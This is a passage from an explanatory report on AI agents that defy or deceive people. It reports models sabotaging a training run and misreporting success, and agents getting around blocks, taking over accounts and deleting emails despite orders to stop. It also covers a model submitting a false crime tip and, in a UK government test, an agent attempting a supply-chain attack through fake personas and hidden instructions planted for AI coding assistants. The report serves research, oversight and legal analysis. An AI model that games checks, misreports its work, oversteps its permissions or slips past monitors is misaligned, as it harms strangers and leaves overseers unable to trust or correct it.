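A model can score zero on a known test because it has learned the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe the original scenarios as fictional ethical dilemmas, which a model can learn to recognise. *Teaching Claude why*, the version on Anthropic's main website, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial dilemmas much like the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic got the same improvement on the test from a small set of examples that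 looked much less like it, in which the AI is not the one facing the dilemma. The company expects this approach to carry over better to new situations.

In July 2026, some of the same researchers published *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a scenario closer to a refusal. They placed models as a team's research agent in a fictional AI laboratory. The team planned a training run that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. According to messages in its workspace, the agent had already objected twice, and the project lead had then told it that the decision was final and restricted where it could post.

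In the run described most fully, Gemini 3.1 Pro noted that cancelling the training job would alert the team, who would probably restart it. It then planted a file of zeros where the training program would load it. The job finished normally and changed almost nothing, and Gemini reported success. It admitted the substitution only when the project lead asked directly which file the job had used.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered 19 times in 20 runs and hid it 11 times. Kimi K2.6 hid one unauthorised action, and the other ten models hid none in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11, but both told the team. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 interfered least, in two and three runs respectively.

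These agents worked around a person's decision but did not act against the person. A second scenario in the same study is harder to classify. GPT-5.5, running on the laptop of a founder who was hiding a payment from investors, passed facts from the founder's files to a lawyer. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors. It acted against the person who refused it, though the evident effect was to protect other people.

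Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the laboratory scenario while testing it on a few models, particularly Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn against ranking models by the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, though it hid its interference only slightly more often in those runs. The figures are better evidence that an agent can act on its own after being overruled than of how often agents would do so.

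### Reports from ordinary use

*Scheming in the wild*, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London published in April 2026, looked for such behaviour outside the laboratory. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what people intended, and calls behaviour with only one of these two features "scheming-related". The researchers searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with words for deception, surprise or alarm, and that contained an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts.

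A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for how strong and credible its evidence was, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged reports of the same event, which left 698 incidents. To check the scoring, they compared Claude's scores with those of two human experts on 52 posts. Claude agreed with the experts' joint verdict slightly more than the experts agreed with each other.

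Most of the evidence was modest. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6 and 29 scored 7. The attack on Shambaugh was the only one to score 8, and none scored 9. That attack was completely public, so it is not scheming by the study's definition, and its high score depends partly on accepting the anonymous operator's denial.

The incidents the study describes individually include many workarounds. When one agent could not delete some files, it looked for a command that the block did not cover. Another lost access to the chat service Discord and took over a second agent's account to keep posting. Gemini, in a planning-only mode, started another agent that had permission to write. When Gemini refused to transcribe a video for Claude Code, Claude Code rewrote the request as help for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. An OpenClaw agent removed hundreds of emails from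 a user's inbox while the user repeatedly told it to stop.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold. The researchers accept several explanations, including more capable models, more people using agents, and users becoming better at noticing and documenting this behaviour. OpenClaw spread during the same months, so reports were likely to rise even if no model's behaviour got worse.

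If the screenshots are real, posts on X can establish that a behaviour has happened outside contrived experiments. They can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many times agents met a similar obstacle and stopped. The posts are also a skewed sample, because X users lean towards programmers and AI enthusiasts, people at companies often can't share what they see, and nobody has a reason to post when an agent quietly gives up. It is also hard to tell disobedience from incompetence. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood the request, but misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation when an agent notices a block and looks for a way past it.

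### Claude on real websites

Developers can search their own records, which removes some of these problems. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour on real websites and systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It got around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

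Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". According to its report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. The developer's own records therefore show the same pattern as the contribution-rules study and many of the posts from X.

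The case that drew the most attention did not involve a refusal. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about killings. Claude filled in the form as someone who might know something about a case. The site's system marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it. Claude treated a real form as practice material, which is not retaliation and probably not persistence either.

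Anthropic found the false homicide tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police department called the delay unacceptable. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The company is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Anthropic had full access to its own transcripts and still took more than two months to notice the tip, so an individual operator who reads only an agent's blog could miss far more.

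### How often agents act against a person

No published figure gives the share of refusals after which an agent acts against the person who refused. The available counts are not measured per refusal, but they all suggest that agents work around a refusal much more often than they act against the person.

*Scheming in the wild* describes about thirty incidents individually. In roughly a dozen, an agent got past a block or ignored an order to stop, and in one, the matplotlib case, it attacked Shambaugh, who had turned it down. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate particular behaviours, so the ratio is only suggestive. The contribution-rules study cites a catalogue of more than 930,000 pull requests by coding agents. Maintainers must have closed a great many of them, but the attack on Shambaugh is the only one of its kind that became widely known in those months.

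*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's safety findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of the model's responses. Clear dishonesty appeared in under 0.0002%, and the monitoring found no overtly malicious actions. Most responses never involve a refusal, so the rate of workarounds after a refusal must be higher than the first figure suggests.

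The largest search looked for cybersecurity incidents rather than responses to refusal. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The search found the four serious break-ins to outside systems that Anthropic already knew about, and nothing else at least as serious. Severe incidents are therefore very rare in Anthropic's own records, but most of the transcripts came from settings where the model could not have reached a stranger. Rates can be far higher in particular settings. In a UK government test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*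 (2026).

The known cases probably overstate the share of incidents in which agents attack people, because a public attack on a named programmer makes a better story than an agent that edits its own permissions. But private threats may be undercounted, because a person whom an agent threatened with something true and embarrassing would have good reason to keep quiet.

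## An agent that pressured a maintainer during a UK government test

Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in the UK government test, and one episode resembles the matplotlib case. An agent tried to get its code into a stranger's open-source project, somebody objected, and the agent responded by deceiving people in public. This time the operator was a government body, which stopped the agent, disclosed the episode and kept the records.

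The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government that tests new AI models, ran the test in late July 2026 to measure how well seven models could break into computer networks. Each agent worked on a cyber range, a simulated company network, and had to retrieve a protected piece of data called the flag. One of the seven models was Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies only to selected partners for cybersecurity work.

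### From the exercise to a real project

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the instructions mistakenly told the agent that the intended route to the flag was off limits. This made the exercise very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to solve within the rules. When its attempts inside the range failed, the agent noticed that a machine there contacted GitHub. It searched GitHub for software that the machine might be downloading, planning to hide malicious code in it and take control of the machine at the next update. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because the attacker tampers with software to reach its users.

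The agent targeted myNetwork, a network-scanning program that had nothing to do with the test. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) traces the choice to coincidences. A project's name matched a keyword from the exercise's theme, and a developer's email domain matched a record stored inside the range. The agent spent 34 hours trying to get its code accepted. Its pull request combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code. If the maintainer had merged it, the code could have infected anyone who worked on the program or later downloaded it.

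### The warning and the invented reviewer

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, came across the pull request by chance while looking for open-source projects to help with. More than 20 internships had turned him down, and he wanted to build a portfolio. He posted a warning that the change contained hidden malware. His account appears in a Reuters story that NDTV published as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*.

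The agent, using the account name miraholt31, insisted that the code was harmless. "I don't think your warning is fair", it wrote in a reply quoted by Constantin. It then swapped the malicious code for a new version and claimed to have fixed an accident. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent said the code had been left over from private testing. The agent also rewrote the history of the proposed change to remove the evidence.

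A second account joined the discussion as Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany who used the program. "Brandt" said she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong with it, and urged the maintainer to accept it. The agent controlled this account too, and used the first account to thank "Brandt" for the independent check. It also sent the developers five file transfers under false names, outside the public thread. Two contained malicious code, and in the other three the agent tried to persuade someone to merge the change. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages.

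Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's own Claude chatbot about it, and both confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer then closed the request, citing security reasons. Demir assumed he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him. Reuters checked his story against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time, but it could not reach the maintainer, whom the agent had tried hardest to persuade.

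Only part of the agent's behavior counts as retaliation in the sense used for the matplotlib case. The agent tried to discredit Demir's warning after he had obstructed it, but in the reported exchanges it attacked his finding, not his character. The maintainer had not yet refused when the pressure began, and the agent invented the reviewer to prevent a refusal.

### Why the counts are not rates

AISI ran the exercise 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, where it registered accounts with public internet services and used them to set up attack tools. The other five models took none in the remaining 44 runs.

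These totals are a poor guide to how often either model would do this. The Hacker News points out that AISI's report does not establish that the two models faced matching conditions. Most of the 19 actions also came from the single long effort against myNetwork. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used those accounts.

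The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had opened internet access so that the agents could download tools, and it had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking requests. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models trained to behave well would not need that instruction. The lack of filters allowed the agent to go ahead with the attack but does not explain why it targeted strangers. The faulty instructions don't fully explain that choice either, since AISI found similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

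AISI found no resulting harm. It added that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because a person was alert, and that no technical barrier in those cases would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

In August, AISI could not say to what extent the model had believed that the people it targeted were part of the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real". The agent still went on to treat the developers as part of the scenario. Two investigations published on 23 October examined whether this mistake had caused the attack.

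### Replaying the attack

Both investigations examined how far the incident was a failure of alignment. AISI (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. Anthropic called the incident "a serious failure of alignment", as quoted by Constantin.

Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point in the transcript and counted how often the model began the attack on the GitHub project. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* gives the rate as 83% for Mythos 5 and between 0 and 13% for three other models. Mythos 5 was therefore likely to attack from that point, but these figures don't measure how likely each model was to reach it.

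AISI used replays to test what the model would do with better information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used a routine feature of long tasks called compaction. When the record of an agent's work grows too long for the model to read, a summary replaces it and the agent continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced its description of real people as "personas" with neutral wording, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

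The researchers started each run from an edited summary. In some runs, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access invented the responses to its commands. In others, they stopped and asked the model directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model.

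After about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs.

The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs, which rightly concerns Järviniemi and colleagues. But the prohibition stopped the attack in the other 22 runs, whereas 16 pieces of information about the victim had not stopped it in any.

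The result is less stark than "attacked every time" suggests, because the researchers counted a run as continuing the attack even if the model only attempted or prepared for a harmful action. They also started every run after the model had planned the attack and was about to carry it out, so the experiment measures how hard the attack was to stop, not how readily the model would think of it.

Like Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm real people, but Opus 5.5 never did. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between answers and actions, and the other models showed at most a slight one.

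### Motivated reasoning

AISI attributes the behaviour to "motivated reasoning" by Mythos 5. In people, this means starting from the conclusion they want and finding reasons for it. Järviniemi and colleagues use the phrase for reasoning that wrongly concludes that the model's approach to its task is safe and acceptable, when a fair reading of the evidence would not support this. A model can reason this way without having feelings or wishes. They suspect that the bias is towards completing assigned tasks, but say this is difficult to analyse.

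Anthropic uses the term in much the same way. Its August publication, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, covers AISI's incident and Anthropic's own, and names motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as the two alignment problems involved. In its own incidents, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 tended in its reasoning to describe real targets as simulated.

To look for the pattern, AISI asked models whether the maintainer was real and listed 15 kinds of bad argument in their answers. The most common, found in 90% of responses, was that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted by the test's designers because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. But many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude to help them write code. Another argument was that the target could not be an outsider because a proper exercise would never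 allow an attack on one. This assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question. In some answers, models cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake, although the date was correct.

All the bad arguments that AISI found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the maintainer was real, and a model arguing for that had good evidence and little need for bad arguments. A second test with a simulated maintainer would show whether the errors always favour the attack or just favour whichever answer is false.

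Two other findings are harder to explain away. Mythos 5 gave bad arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. When the researchers repeated their question after every turn of the runs with 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Reliance on what it had already written might account for some of the drift, but the answers moved in the direction that suited the task.

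The replays also suggest that the false conclusion did not drive the attack. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because its reasoning classed the maintainer as simulated, clarifications that corrected its answers should have made it attack less, but they didn't. In many runs the model gave no justification. Across the models, only 11 to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. The runs without such reasoning are better described as a plain failure to consider the victim than as "motivated reasoning".

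Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that all of this relies on text that the models produced about themselves. They hypothesize that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. The contribution-rules researchers suspected a similar imbalance in coding agents. AISI had no access to the details of Anthropic's training, so its evidence for the hypothesis is indirect.

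Motivated reasoning also makes agents harder to supervise. Developers use programs to monitor a model's reasoning, and these may not flag an attack that the model describes as a legitimate part of an exercise. Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of its own incidents for this reason. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic believes its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in the AISI test immediately. The two statements concern different incidents, so both may be true.

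### Why newer models did better

AISI also tested whether attacks like the one in July would occur in other exercises. It built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. It counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as an open-source maintainer. The table also lists the main reason found in each model's reasoning for not going through with an attack.

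| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
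| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models attempted delivery at least once, so the behaviour is not confined to Mythos 5 or to Anthropic. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it found no workable way to, and it might have done so in an easier setting. Opus 4.8 ran out of room before reaching the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% is probably too low. Opus 5 was one of the models tested, and it also ran the simulations and classified the results, so its own score calls for some caution.

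Such figures may overstate or understate the danger a model poses, depending on what it notices about its surroundings. A model that recognises a simulated internet may attack because nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. A model may also behave better than it otherwise would because it recognises that its conduct is being tested.

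The second kind of awareness makes it hard to tell why Anthropic's newer models behaved better. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models, which attacked rarely or never, raised it much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing over whether the newer models improved through training or through awareness of being evaluated. AISI's paper, however, states that AISI cannot confidently separate the two explanations, and does not deny that training helped.

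The reasons in the table do not show whether a model declined because of better training or because it had spotted an ethics test, since it would decline the attack as out of scope in either case. Anthropic's replays raise a similar doubt, because a newer model might recognise that it is in a replay.

Models also reason about simulation in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often this appears in the company's internal traffic. They recommend that testers take harmful behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the victims as fictional, as it did with real people in July.

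### A known operator and an unknown one

Both agents' immediate aim was to get a pull request accepted. The matplotlib agent, MJ Rathbun, had harmless code and a complaint it could make in public, so it attacked Shambaugh's reputation. Anthropic has described the agent's post about him as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. The AISI agent was seeking access to a machine. Its code was malicious and needed someone to vouch for it, so the agent used invented reputations.

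Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with software, but Demir and the maintainer did not. The AISI agent posed as two people and used an anonymity network, which hides where traffic comes from. Demir learned that he had been dealing with an agent because the operator told him. It is unclear whether an outsider could have traced the accounts, and the same question arises in other cases where the operator stays silent.

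AISI was a competent operator, but it had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI noticed them only when its general security monitoring picked up the anonymised traffic. Within about an hour of the alert, it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, left that agent running for days after complaints arrived.

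By the time AISI published its report, a week after the alert, it had notified GitHub, contacted the people affected and helped remove what the agent had left behind. Removal protects other users from malicious code but also takes evidence out of public view, and Reuters had to work from archived messages. Shambaugh, by contrast, had asked GitHub to leave the agent's account in place.

The largest difference from the MJ Rathbun case is how much investigators could find out afterwards. AISI has the full transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and researchers at AISI and Anthropic read them unredacted, so they could check AISI's statement that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. They could also restart the run, change one thing and see what happened. For MJ Rathbun, the answer to whether anyone told it to act as it did still rests on its anonymous operator's word.

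An operator investigating itself has an interest in the result, as does the company that made the model. AISI did admit mistakes, including being too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. It is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for review.

AISI has therefore met two of the three parts of accountability, by identifying itself and by explaining what happened. It has also tightened limits on internet access, introduced live monitoring and searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. The third part, sanction, is missing. AISI's report mentions no penalty for anyone and no compensation for the people its agent deceived. The incident may still have harmed AISI, because eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some external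 cyber evaluations and withheld its next model from the UK's pre-release tests.

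## The case that the operator is responsible

AISI publicly explained its agent's conduct, although nobody there had ordered the agent to deceive people. MJ Rathbun's operator also denied giving an order but offered much less than AISI did. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operator wrote to Shambaugh, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

Shambaugh had already said that whoever deployed the agent was responsible for its conduct. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, so the law should hold that person or company responsible for what the agent does, just as a company has to honour a contract that its human agent signs.

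The case for holding operators responsible is that they chose to run the agent, gained from it, could limit or stop it, and could foresee that it might do this kind of harm. An operator who ordered the attack would be responsible without this argument. The harder question is how much responsibility remains if the operator's statement is true.

### Choice, gain, control and foresight

The operator chose to run the agent. Somebody had to install OpenClaw, create the accounts, and send the agent to look for strangers' projects. Even if the agent wrote "Don't stand down" into its own personality file, the operator had picked a framework whose default file invites such edits.

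Gain is the weakest of the four claims. The operator called the project a social experiment, and there is no good evidence that it made money. Shambaugh suspects that the operator became too interested in the experiment to end it once the story spread. That interest would be a kind of benefit, but Shambaugh is guessing. Gain matters mainly to fairness, because people who benefit from a risky activity shouldn't leave strangers to bear the harm. Negligence law doesn't require gain, so a driver who speeds for no reason still has to pay for the damage they cause.

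The operator had more control than the statement suggests. In telling the agent "You respond, dont ask me", the operator chose to give up review, and could have reversed that choice at any time or stopped the agent on the day of the attack. One reader of Shambaugh's blog summed up the operator's defence as "I only pulled the trigger, but didn't look". Another thought it was closer to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. If the operator's account is true, the second comparison is more accurate, but the operator was still seriously careless.

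Whether the operator could have foreseen the harm depends on how one describes the harm. On 4 February, a week before the attack, Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reported that a North Carolina engineer's agent had bombarded him and his wife with messages and spammed random contacts. An attentive operator therefore had reason to expect an unsupervised OpenClaw agent to bother strangers. A personal attack is different from spam, and few people would have predicted an essay about a maintainer's insecurity. But people already knew that language models state falsehoods fluently, and this agent had a blog, instructions to write about its dealings on GitHub, a personality file that repeatedly encouraged it to push back, and nobody checking its posts. It was fairly easy to foresee that it might publish something false or abusive about someone.

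Once the agent had reported the complaints, the operator knew about the problem and no longer had to foresee it. The operator told the agent to act more professionally and left it running until six days after the attack. As far as Shambaugh knows, the agent attacked nobody else in that time, so the main harm the operator knowingly allowed was that the post stayed online.

### Negligence

People harmed by someone's carelessness ordinarily sue for negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025).

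In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand set out a common test of whether someone took enough care. It compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose reading one of the agent's posts takes five minutes, worth $2, and an unread post has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $5,000 of damage. The expected damage is $5, so a careful operator would read the post. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected damage is 50 cents, and reading every post costs more than it saves. Even then, the operator could have the software hold only posts that name a person for review, which would take much less time. Nobody knows the real probability, so this example shows only that the operator's duty to read posts could depend on it.

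Courts have not settled how much supervision is enough. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) lists as an open question when a failure to supervise AI becomes negligent. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, expects English courts to apply negligence law in most cases where the parties have no contract, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms*. The taskforce's statement does not bind any court.

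A negligence claim would also fit what some other agents do better than what MJ Rathbun did. If an agent deletes a stranger's files, the loss is easy to recognise and price. Damage to reputation usually falls under defamation law, and American courts are reluctant to let claimants avoid the limits of defamation law by calling the same complaint negligence.

### Testing the attack post for defamation

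Shambaugh calls the attack defamatory, and so does much of the press. To prove defamation under American law, a claimant has to identify a false statement of fact that damaged their reputation, show that the defendant published it to someone else, and prove the required degree of fault. A court would assess each statement in the post separately.

The post pointed out that Shambaugh had closed a change promising a 36% speed-up after having one of his own accepted for a 25% speed-up. The comparison was unfair, but both facts are accurate, so they cannot support a defamation claim. Calling him a hypocrite because of them is an opinion, since readers can see the facts behind it and disagree.

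"It's insecurity, plain and simple" is probably an opinion, though it is harder to classify because a person either felt threatened or didn't. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies a fact that can be proved false. But American courts often protect a guess about motive when the writer discloses the facts behind it. The post's guess rested mainly on Shambaugh's short comment and his public record of contributions. Readers also had little reason to think that a coding agent had inside knowledge of a stranger's feelings.

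The post also described the closure as discrimination. A court would probably treat this as rhetoric because no discrimination law protects software, though accusing an employer of breaking such a law can be a statement of fact.

The hallucinated details that Shambaugh mentions but does not identify could be a better basis for a claim. If, to take an invented example, the post had said he secretly deleted other people's contributions, the project's records could disprove the accusation, and it would damage a maintainer's reputation.

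All these statements appeared in the same post, so the same party published all of them. The agent cannot be a defendant, because it is not a legal person. The operator controlled the account and could post to the blog. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, counts communication through a negligent act as publication. It also makes people liable if they deliberately and unreasonably fail to remove defamatory material that they know is on property they control. The operator's six days of inaction seem to fit that rule, although courts may hesitate to extend it from physical property to a blog.

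The operator might then invoke Section 230, an American statute that protects users and online services from liability for what someone else writes. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (Reason, 2026) that the statute would not protect an AI company whose program invents an accusation. Similar reasoning probably applies to an operator who set up an agent to write a blog, though the operator could reply that the words came from a developer's model.

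A private person suing over a matter of public concern must show that the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true, while a public figure must show "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. Shambaugh was probably a private person, because a defendant cannot turn someone into a public figure by attacking them.

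The difference between negligence and actual malice would matter a great deal to this operator. Not reading the blog is evidence of negligence, but it is also a nearly complete defense against a claim of actual malice, because the operator couldn't have doubted statements they hadn't seen. A similar problem arises in the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over its AI tools' statements about him. A judge refused to dismiss that suit in July, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the suit's unusual theory of how to prove actual malice.

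Shambaugh might recover little even if he could prove that a sentence was false and that the operator was negligent. When the subject is of public concern, American constitutional law generally limits private claimants who prove only negligence to compensation for actual injury. His injury might be small, because many people who read his account took his side.

Canadian law is more favourable to claimants. In *When AI Speaks For Itself*, which discusses the matplotlib case, Reingold (2026) explains that a claimant in Canada doesn't have to prove carelessness or intent. The words must tend to lower the person's reputation, refer to that person, and reach at least one other person. A court might also treat an operator as a publisher for giving an agent its role and objectives, or for leaving out safeguards. Defendants can still rely on the defences of truth and fair comment, so the passage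 about the percentages would be safe and the one about insecurity might be. The choice of law could therefore decide the case, and it isn't publicly known where this operator lives.

### Harassment and the problem of intent

Harassment laws don't depend on whether a statement is false, but many require intent, repeated conduct or both. The US federal cyberstalking statute requires an intent to harm, harass or intimidate, and at least two acts. The agent published the attack, linked to it from the pull request, and then wrote a log of the episode that described people who block a valid contribution out of fear of AI as "protecting their ego". Those may be enough acts, but by the operator's account, no human intended any of them.

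England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 also requires conduct on at least two occasions, but it is less demanding about the defendant's state of mind, because it covers people who ought to know that their conduct amounts to harassment. A court would have to decide whether someone who leaves an agent running is pursuing a course of conduct. The agent's known attacks on Shambaugh came within about two hours, perhaps before the operator had heard of any of them, and the agent then apologised. A claim would be much stronger against an operator whose agent pursued one person for weeks.

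Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports law firms' view that no court has considered how to determine intent when an AI program, rather than a human, breaks into a computer network. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* summarises the argument of law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin that, because AI agents have no intentions, the law assigns responsibility to the human or company they act for. This argument identifies who should be held responsible, but it does not establish the intent to harass that a statute may require.

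Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose a way to infer intent from conduct. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, they would consider:

- how far the system went beyond what a person directed
- whether it pursued its goal past obstacles
- whether its design invited people to trust it
- how difficult its behaviour is to explain
- the setting in which someone deployed it

MJ Rathbun went well beyond its instructions, persisted after a refusal, and behaved in ways that are very hard to reconstruct. But nothing suggests that it was built to win Shambaugh's trust, and a code-hosting site is not an especially high-risk setting. These factors are not yet a legal test, and they are more useful for deciding whether to treat the attack as intentional than for deciding whether to attribute that intention to this operator.

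### Liability without fault

Strict liability would remove most of these arguments, because the claimant would not have to prove carelessness or intent. The law already applies it to owners of wild animals, who generally have to pay for injuries caused by the animals' dangerous nature, even if they were careful. Owners of domestic animals traditionally face strict liability only if they had reason to know that the particular animal was dangerous.

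An agent that can rewrite its own character is somewhat like a wild animal, though most OpenClaw agents seem to annoy people at worst. Under the rule for domestic animals, the operator would not be strictly liable for the attack on Shambaugh, but would be for any attack on someone else after the complaints arrived.

Courts also apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where a serious risk remains even if everyone takes reasonable care. Running a coding agent fits this rule poorly, because the rule mainly concerns physical harm and an operator can remove much of the risk to other people's reputations by approving posts before they appear. Agents that attack computer networks would fit better, since the AISI incident showed that a competent operator can lose control of one.

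The taskforce starts from the rule that, in England, a loss stays with the person who suffers it unless someone was at fault. Strict liability for defective products applies to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. The taskforce also rejects the idea that an operator could be liable for an agent as an employer is for an employee, because AI has no legal personality. Schneier's comparison with human agents is therefore, at least in England, a proposal for what the law should do.

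### Autonomy as an excuse

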